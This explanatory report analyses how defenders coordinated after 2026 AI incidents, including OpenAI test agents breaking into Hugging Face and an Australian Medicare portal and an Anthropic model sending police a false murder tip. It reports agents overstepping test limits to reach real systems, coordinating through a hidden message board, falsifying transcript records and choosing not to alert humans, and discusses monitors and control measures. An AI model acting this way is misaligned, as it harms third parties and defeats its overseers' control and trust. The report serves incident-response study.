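# Coordination failures among defenders responding to fast-moving AI incidents

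## What counts as an AI incident, who responds, and how delay is measured

An AI incident is an event in which the use, malfunction or unauthorised action of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set for the system. Responding to one usually takes several organisations. The company that built the system can switch it off, but the damage may be on computers that belong to someone else. The owner of those computers may not know that an AI system caused it, and a government that wants an explanation has to ask for records it does not hold. A defender is anyone who helps stop an incident or repair the damage, whether a company, a victim, a researcher or a public body.

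Computer security has had this problem for decades, and most of the older evidence comes from there. The problem became urgent for AI in 2026, mainly because of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running commands. In the first eight months of that year, several agents being tested reached the live internet and acted on real organisations' systems. Some of those organisations learned of this only weeks or months later, from the company whose agent was responsible.

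### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

US officials were still settling the vocabulary during these events. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, proposed sorting incidents by the AI system's role. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or tampering with its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of the system causes harm, as when a criminal gets useful help from a chatbot or a model fails inside critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes its test environment without harming anyone fits neither category well.

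Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. The limit can be implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that someone hid in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. The threshold for a "significant" action remains open, since the agencies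 list severity scores among their areas for future work.

The NSA's own press release (2026) described control incidents less precisely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an escape that affected no outsider might not count. The joint document is the better guide, because the agencies state there that a control incident "may or may not affect an external party".

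A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but plainly could have. The agencies similarly define a control near miss as an occurrence with a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. For example, a technician might mistakenly leave a test environment connected to the internet while the agent happens to stay inside the simulation. There would be no victim to notice the mistake, but the agent might leave the simulation on the next run. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues for collecting near misses because over time they reveal which safeguards keep almost failing.

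The agencies also distinguished control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. Hoefer illustrates the difference with a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had set a model to practise on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model, which nobody had hacked, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it.

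One event can be both an AI incident and a cybersecurity incident. When Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests in 2026, the models were the source and the organisations' systems were the target. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear, because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that the agencies quote covers violations of law and acceptable use policies as well as break-ins. An agent that submits false statements to a government website could arguably qualify.

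This distinction matters for coordination because it changes who is likely to raise the alarm. The owner of a hacked computer has some chance of noticing the intruder. In a control incident, whoever runs the agent often has the best evidence, and the people affected may notice nothing odd.

These agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write "advanced AI", so their documents refer to "SI control incidents". NIST's AI centre, which took part in the May workshop as CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October. A system called SI need not exceed human abilities. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, used "SI model" for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

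### What each defender can see and do

The same defender rarely has both evidence and authority. The developer has the best evidence. It keeps transcripts, which record step by step what a model read, wrote and did, and it can stop, restrict or retrain the model. But a company can hold transcripts for months without reading them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its security test runs only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review found the three break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

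It also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic had the records all along, but both times someone outside the company prompted it to look.

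A victim can see its own server logs and has full authority to close the security hole and change the passwords, but it may not notice the intrusion. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the incidents. The models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords probably does not watch its logs closely. Even an alert victim may see only an unfamiliar address and some strange commands, with nothing to connect them to an AI company.

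Platforms such as code hosts, email providers and cloud companies can see accounts and traffic across many victims, delete accounts and warn users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed that help in the summer of 2026. In nine of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) lists fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub, deceptive emails and attempts to manipulate the people who maintain software there. AISI had the transcripts, and GitHub controlled the site and could contact its users. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users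 it had dealt with.

AISI had unusually good access for an outside researcher because it had run the tests itself. Most researchers have only a model's public version and what the developer publishes, and developers leave things out. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are decent reasons, but they leave outsiders unable to check whether the right people got a warning.

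A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security incidents, matches them with one another and passes on warnings. It depends on what people send in, and it usually cannot order a private company to do anything.

Regulators and legislators have authority but little evidence. For example, in a follow-up letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, the signatories ask for the second time whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. They also ask whether anyone had collected network logs, and whose job it was to review them. They write that Anthropic's reply to their 10 August letter did not address the question about traffic. Members of Congress were still asking for basic facts about detection after the company had publicly disclosed the incident.

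Reporting an incident to an authority does not contain the damage. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a one-way notice to an authority within a set period, from incident response, in which internal teams and affected parties contain the damage in real time. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. Its members have an interest in saying so because such duties would bind them, but the distinction is sound.

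### Coordination failure

A coordination failure is a response that is slower or worse than the defenders' combined knowledge and powers would have allowed. A bad outcome alone does not prove one. If an agent left no trace that any defender could have read, a late response is a technical failure, because better communication would not have helped. The mistake that starts an incident is not a coordination failure in this sense either. Anthropic traced the three break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which left the test environment connected to the internet. That misunderstanding was a cause of the incident, not a delay in responding to it.

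Bad faith is harder to separate from coordination failure because outsiders see the same silence in both cases. Deliberately concealing an incident is not a coordination failure, but to recognize concealment, outsiders need to know what the company knew and when, and the company holds those records. Some cases also fall in between. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that delays its report for a week while its lawyers review the draft is hardly acting in bad faith, but the delay is a coordination failure because a different rule about how others may use the report could have shortened it.

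### The five delays

The time between an event and its repair has five parts. Detection delay runs from the event until a defender notices it. Attribution delay runs from detection until the defenders know whose system caused the event. Notification delay runs from when a defender knows about the event until that defender tells those affected or responsible. Receipt delay runs from when a notice is sent until someone able to act on it reads it, which can take a long time if nobody watches the inbox. Action delay runs from then until the fix, shutdown or warning that the notice calls for.

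In the simplest case, these intervals follow one another and add up to the total delay. They can overlap when a victim discloses an incident before anyone has attributed it, and adding the disclosure and attribution delays would then count some days twice. For example, Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July 2026 without naming a culprit, five days before a joint statement identified OpenAI, as Straight Arrow News reports in *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. If a developer has to notify several victims, each has its own notification, receipt and action delay.

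The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police is a convenient case for measuring delay because the main dates are public, most of them in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on the police department's website for unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and it claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The message asked the police to get in touch but gave no name or contact details, as Stan reported. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

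Because of that omission, the tip does not clearly fit the agencies' definition. The model broke no explicit rule about forms, so the event is a control incident only if there was an implicit limit against giving false information to the police and the action was significant. Anthropic listed the tip among sensitive forms that Claude had submitted "when it should not have".

The tip ended up as spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic told the department that it had discovered the incident on 28 September. The company notified the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives 7 October as the notification date.

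| Delay | Philadelphia tip | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Attribution | Anthropic found its own model's action | none |
| Notification | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| Receipt | police date their knowledge to the day of the notice | less than a day |
| Action | no investigator had the tip; public disclosure followed on 9 October | 2 days to disclosure |

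The police did not hear of the tip for 81 days, and they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic representatives. The complaint combines two delays that have different remedies. Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and reporting took the other nine. A rule requiring Anthropic to tell the police within three days of discovery would have moved the notice from 7 October to 1 October, still 75 days after the tip. This breakdown relies on Anthropic's own date for the discovery, which outsiders have no obvious way to check.

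Much of the 72 days looks like one company's failure to examine its own records. Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, nineteen days before it found the tip, but it had designed that search to find unauthorised access to other people's systems. It later described the form submissions and similar behaviour as significantly less severe than the break-ins. The nine-day delay in notification is a clearer coordination failure, since by then one defender knew what had happened and the other did not. The same report covered cases at several other organisations, and Anthropic may have spent some of the nine days tracing and contacting them.

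Attribution took no time here only because the developer detected the event. If a Philadelphia detective had become suspicious of the tip in July, detection would have been quick, but attribution would have been slow and might never have succeeded, because an anonymous form offers very little to trace. A short delay at one stage can therefore lead to a long one at the next, depending on who notices the event first.

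An incident is fast-moving when its harm can spread within hours while these delays run to days or months. The Philadelphia tip was not fast-moving. It sat among the spam, which is why the 81-day delay did so little harm. An agent that has broken into a server can do harm much faster, because it can work through the night, many copies can run at once, and one stolen password may open the next system. If each such step took six hours, for example, nine days of notification delay would allow 36 steps, and 72 days of detection delay would allow 288.

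Detection delays of that length have occurred in real break-ins. The earliest of the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the company began its review only after OpenAI's statement of 21 July, at least 82 days later. Anthropic did not notice the January intrusion for at least six months. The ten practices recommended by NIST, NSA and CISA include mechanisms that rapidly block or terminate an agent once a developer detects an incident. These would shorten the action delay but not the detection delay.

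## Case report: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI published the statement that prompted Anthropic to search its records. Hugging Face had by then spent a week investigating a break-in without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI had spent the last two days of that week investigating the same event from its own side. Both companies later published timelines, and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts, so parts of the response can be followed hour by hour.

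The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI, which published its technical report on 26 August, ran the test in an environment without direct internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from developing such attacks, to measure the most they could do. The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login credentials left exposed online with previously unreported software flaws. No one had told them to go there. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass them anyway.

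### From the break-in to the joint statement

The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on Wednesday 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but they found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

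On 9 July the agents took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a base. Confidential data first left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By Sunday the agents had administrator access to several clusters of the company's machines.

A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, then stopped at about 01:30 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended them, but they do not know which. The attack had thus already weakened when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July and asked Modal to close the base. The last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place at 14:14 that day, according to the company's summary in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 94% of the roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions took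 place before that Monday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model powered the system and considered two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards defeated and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to change their access tokens.

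OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion, but the two companies were discussing whether it was also a victim.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around Artifactory. Agents in the same kind of test were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 but did not yet see any link to Hugging Face.

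OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on 20 July that their incidents were connected. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The companies announced the connection on 21 July.

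### The length of each delay

| Delay | Measured between | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | first theft of data, 11 July 04:38, and lock-out, 13 July | at most 2 days 10 hours |
| Detection by OpenAI | first internet access, 8 July 00:06, and alert, 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Attribution | lock-out, 13 July, and matching of credentials, 20 July | 7 days |
| Notification, Hugging Face to the public | 13 and 16 July | 3 days |
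| Receipt of that disclosure by OpenAI | 16 and 17 July | 1 day or less |
| Action by OpenAI after reading it | 17 July and first shutdowns, 19 July | 2 days |
| Receipt and action on OpenAI's own alert | 12:03 and 17:37 on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Notification, OpenAI to Hugging Face | 20 July | same day |

These intervals overlap, so they do not add up to a total. About nine days passed between the first data theft and the matching of the credentials, and the search for the culprit took seven of them. Hugging Face's detection time is an upper limit because its disclosure does not give the hour of the first alarm. The company later changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some signals had waited over the weekend.

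Attribution was slow because each company held evidence that only the other could interpret. Hugging Face's disclosure included no server addresses or account names that readers could compare with their own logs. If it had named the Artifactory server, someone at OpenAI might have recognised it on 17 July. But it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the name by then, and publishing such details can warn an attacker who is still active.

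OpenAI was better placed to connect the intrusion to its own tests. It had tens of thousands of agents running hacking tests, and it knew that agents in the same test had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier. It then read about a swarm of agents using what looked like security-research software. Its report does not show that anyone there asked on 17 July whether the agents might be its own.

The week did Hugging Face relatively little harm, since it had already shut the agents out. OpenAI suffered most of the harm. If it had stopped the tests on 17 July, the agents would probably not have taken over part of its infrastructure on 19 July.

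### Where the accounts differ

Press reports gave OpenAI a shorter detection delay than its own timeline does. On 25 July, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. According to OpenAI's report, the alert came eleven and a half days after the agents first accessed the internet and a little over eight days after the first theft from Hugging Face. Reuters dated the first signs inside OpenAI to the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which is consistent with the alert on Sunday 19 July.

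The two companies' accounts also begin at different times. OpenAI's account of the escape begins on 8 July, and Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, with the logs it recovered from the Modal customer's environment. The length of the attack therefore depends on which events are counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives two and a half days, which fits the time from the first stolen data to the last action, while Hugging Face's full window is four and a half days.

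Sources also disagree on the date of OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives 16 July, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. The difference affects only whether OpenAI responded to the disclosure at once or a day later.

A larger disagreement concerns May. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses nearly two months before the break-in, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI's August report describes agents using leaked Hugging Face tokens on 13 and 26 May, but no probing for weaknesses. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May activity with the July attack.

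### The outage of 4 July

OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June its security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to move through the network. On-call staff still decided to let the run continue. The public learned of this alert sixty days later, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and others covered the technical report.

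Heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash the next day found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the system. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. A rebuilt version was running at 01:16 on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The repair kept the agents off the internet for just under 47 hours.

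OpenAI had repaired the software, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also trained its research prototype, the model behind most of the attack, during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet route existed. Once the tests restarted, new agents rebuilt the board by a different method.

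If OpenAI had treated the outage as an AI incident, the responders would have had to ask why the agents broke into Artifactory, as well as how. Staff who study model behaviour could have looked for the answer in the transcripts before anyone approved a restart. They might have removed the impossible tasks or kept the research model out of the test. Keeping the tests off for another week would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion at that time, even if the software still had flaws.

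OpenAI could also have warned Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had been using leaked Hugging Face accounts in May. That warning would have given Hugging Face a suspect as soon as it detected the break-in, though it is uncertain how much OpenAI knew in early July. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI does not say whether that team had seen the Hugging Face tokens.

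Recognition alone might not have been enough, since the responders of 27 June knew that test agents were behind the scanning and still let the run continue. Their decision is easier to understand because the test was meant to make models hack things, so an agent attacking a server would not look out of place. Defenders also had no agreed category for the event at the time. The takeover of Artifactory looks like a control incident, but NIST, NSA and CISA did not publish their definition of that term until three months later.

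OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognize the significance of the message board when Artifactory went down. Its responders had identified the board on 27 June. This was a coordination failure within one company, since some staff knew what the agents were doing but the people deciding about the restart did not understand it.

### Monitoring that was not running

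OpenAI already had a system that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security, but it had mostly used the system on internal coding work, not on research runs such as these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by 10 July, nine days before the alert that started the response.

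That estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the estimate itself, after studying the attack. The report gives no figure for false alarms, which affect how seriously a tired on-call engineer takes a page. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of commands, which is a warning for anyone who monitors only actions. The falsifications were small tests, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

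The agents did not raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking but did not. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that there was nobody to tell.

Paging responders more than a day earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on the page, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June. To address this, OpenAI's plan now calls for responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

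The company is centralising its incident response as well. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, such as agents evading limits or coordinating without permission, to its AI safety response plan. The procedure will define severity levels, name the teams that must take part and specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts would have mattered on 7 July. The plan sets a 30-minute deadline for internal alerts but none for notices to affected parties, which it covers "where appropriate". The plan might therefore have prevented the break-in without making it easier for a victim to find out whose agents were in its systems.

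### The refused forensic requests

After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions, so that it could reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models through their paid interfaces. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and were blocked by the providers' safety systems, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

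Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attack records and the credentials in them never left its systems. It reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company has not published how much time it lost to the refusals. The refusals did not affect the first detection, which came from Hugging Face's own automated sorting of security alerts.

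The researchers who later worked at OpenAI had the same trouble. Their analysis ran into OpenAI's filters for hacking content until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and they called this version crucial. By 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face began investigating, OpenAI had also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams greater use of its models.

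Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, sees the case as strong evidence that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The attacking agents had no filters, while the defenders' models did. Hugging Face made the same comparison, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

There is a good case for the refusals, because a filter works from the text of a request, and a criminal who wants help with an exploit can claim to be an investigator. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had originally considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding software flaws, and that it released Fable 5 only after adding guardrails. The attack also supports the refusals, because it came from models whose filters OpenAI had turned off. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many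 of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

This protection rarely affects most customers. In the launch text that appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic explains that Fable passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, and that more than 95% of sessions never trigger the switch. That average doesn't describe a company in the middle of a break-in, whose requests consist almost entirely of attack code. According to Forlini, Opus was also among the models that refused, so falling back to a weaker model did not solve the problem.

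The refusals led to a coordination failure because the providers could have lifted the block if they had had a quick way to learn who was asking. Loosening the filters for everyone would also help attackers, so it would be better to verify security teams before they need access, as OpenAI's programme does. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, although a small company may not be able to afford the hardware.

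### Other parties drawn in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that its investigation had found the agents used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack. It said the agents had used one account as a base and another for storage, and had only read data from the other two. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of the services eight days after it had identified its own role.

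From 9 July, the agents used a base belonging to a customer of Modal, which was running a public application that required no login. Modal's own platform was not breached, but Modal does not appear to have noticed the activity before Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July. Reuters first made Modal's involvement public on 28 July, fifteen days later. Headlines such as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) could suggest that the agents had broken into Modal itself. Hugging Face amended its technical timeline on 29 July to make clear that they had not. OpenAI's report gives no date on which anyone told the customer.

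The storage account was on a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The agents had found a user's leaked password for it, and from 9 to 13 July they kept stolen credentials and attack files there. OpenAI discovered the account while analysing its own incident on 19 and 20 July, at least ten days after the agents began using it. It then arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view. Neither the service nor the account's owner seems to have raised an alarm. OpenAI has not published when it told either of them, so their notification delays cannot be calculated.

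Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion to law enforcement, when the attacker was still unknown. According to its disclosure of 16 July, it had already reported by then, at least four days before anyone could tell the authorities that the attacker was OpenAI. Forlini could not establish when, or whether, the company had contacted the FBI, and the bureau declined to comment.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

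OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed.

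OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier escapes in May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the company's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers state that the report discloses any important removals.

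The researchers planned to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and the full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day. They returned on 5 and 6 August and traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them. The transcripts they had did not include most of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that those transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

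For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search. The researchers estimate that the agents in the final collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The researchers learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a much less complete account. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but they depended heavily on the company to find the right records.

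Three researchers had six days, too little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the researchers caught late, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The Decoder reports that METR's own standard for a full investigation includes running the models involved and searching their training data. The researchers could not run the research prototype because OpenAI had locked it away.

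Their report is strong evidence about how the agents behaved but much weaker evidence about the response. The researchers did not examine why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. They saw one transcript from before the rebuild of Artifactory and no message-board entries from 26 June to 6 July, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Hugging Face can check the dates OpenAI contacted it, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for when its internal alert happened and what its staff knew before then. No one has explained why so many of the agents stopped on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut the others out.

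## Case reports: telling public bodies and website owners

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the July intrusion on the day it discovered the connection, which was easy because the two companies were already writing to each other. It took far longer to tell the Australian government about a break-in three weeks before the July intrusion. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia learned of this from an email in September.

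The case is unusually well documented. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, uses these messages for a chronology that follows a notice both before it was sent and after it arrived.

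### From the access to the email

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on Friday 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). It needed no account or password, because the portal's public page let it pass commands straight to the server. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

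Services Australia did not notice the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI also missed it at first, and found it only while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI learned of its part in that intrusion on 20 July, when the Medicare break-in was already a month old. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in internally.

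OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell anyone in Australia. At 2:42 a.m. that Thursday it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

| Delay | Measured between | Length | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | access, 19 June, and OpenAI's internal record, 12 August | at most 54 days | OpenAI |
| Attribution | OpenAI found its own model's action | none | |
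| Notification of the agency | 12 August and email, 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Receipt | email, 10 September 02:42, and reading, 11 September 14:12 | 35 hours 30 minutes | government |
| Action: confirming the flaw | 11 and 15 September | 4 days | government |
| Notification of the Prime Minister's office | 11 September and about 19 September | 8 days | government |
| Reply to OpenAI | 11 and 22 September | 11 days | government |
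| Notification of the public | 11 and 24 September | 13 days | government |

The last four rows overlap. The company accounted for 83 of the 97 days between the break-in and the public announcement, and the government for the other 14. Press accounts often give 84 days for the company's part, but that figure combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

The 29 days matter more than their share of the total suggests, because OpenAI knew during that time that anyone on the internet could run commands on a government server. If a criminal had found the flaw in late August, Services Australia would have had no warning, although OpenAI could have given one.

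### How the notice moved through the government

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. A daily check should find an email within 24 hours, but the agency took almost 36 hours to find this one, so Thursday's check either missed it or did not happen. Analysts at the agency's security operations centre are on duty around the clock, but the email went to a mailbox that other staff checked during the day. Copying everything in that mailbox to the operations centre would probably have removed most of the receipt delay at very little cost.

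The security team began sorting through the email on Friday afternoon but did not start checking whether the flaw was real until Monday 14 September. Some warnings at Hugging Face also seem to have waited over a weekend in July. That Monday, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability", and staff were already working on repairs by then. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking their own organisation's systems. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which handles incident reports for the whole country, the same day, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

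The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details three days later, on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email.

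The wording of that email may explain some of this. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and wrote that "an OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". Security researchers now often use AI models to find flaws and report them in good faith, and a busy reader could easily mistake the email for one of those reports. Further down, the email makes clear that the model had read files on the server. But the staff who received it reproduced the flaw and fixed it, as they would for a vulnerability report. A report of a break-in by another company's AI system would also have called for someone to phone that company and tell ministers.

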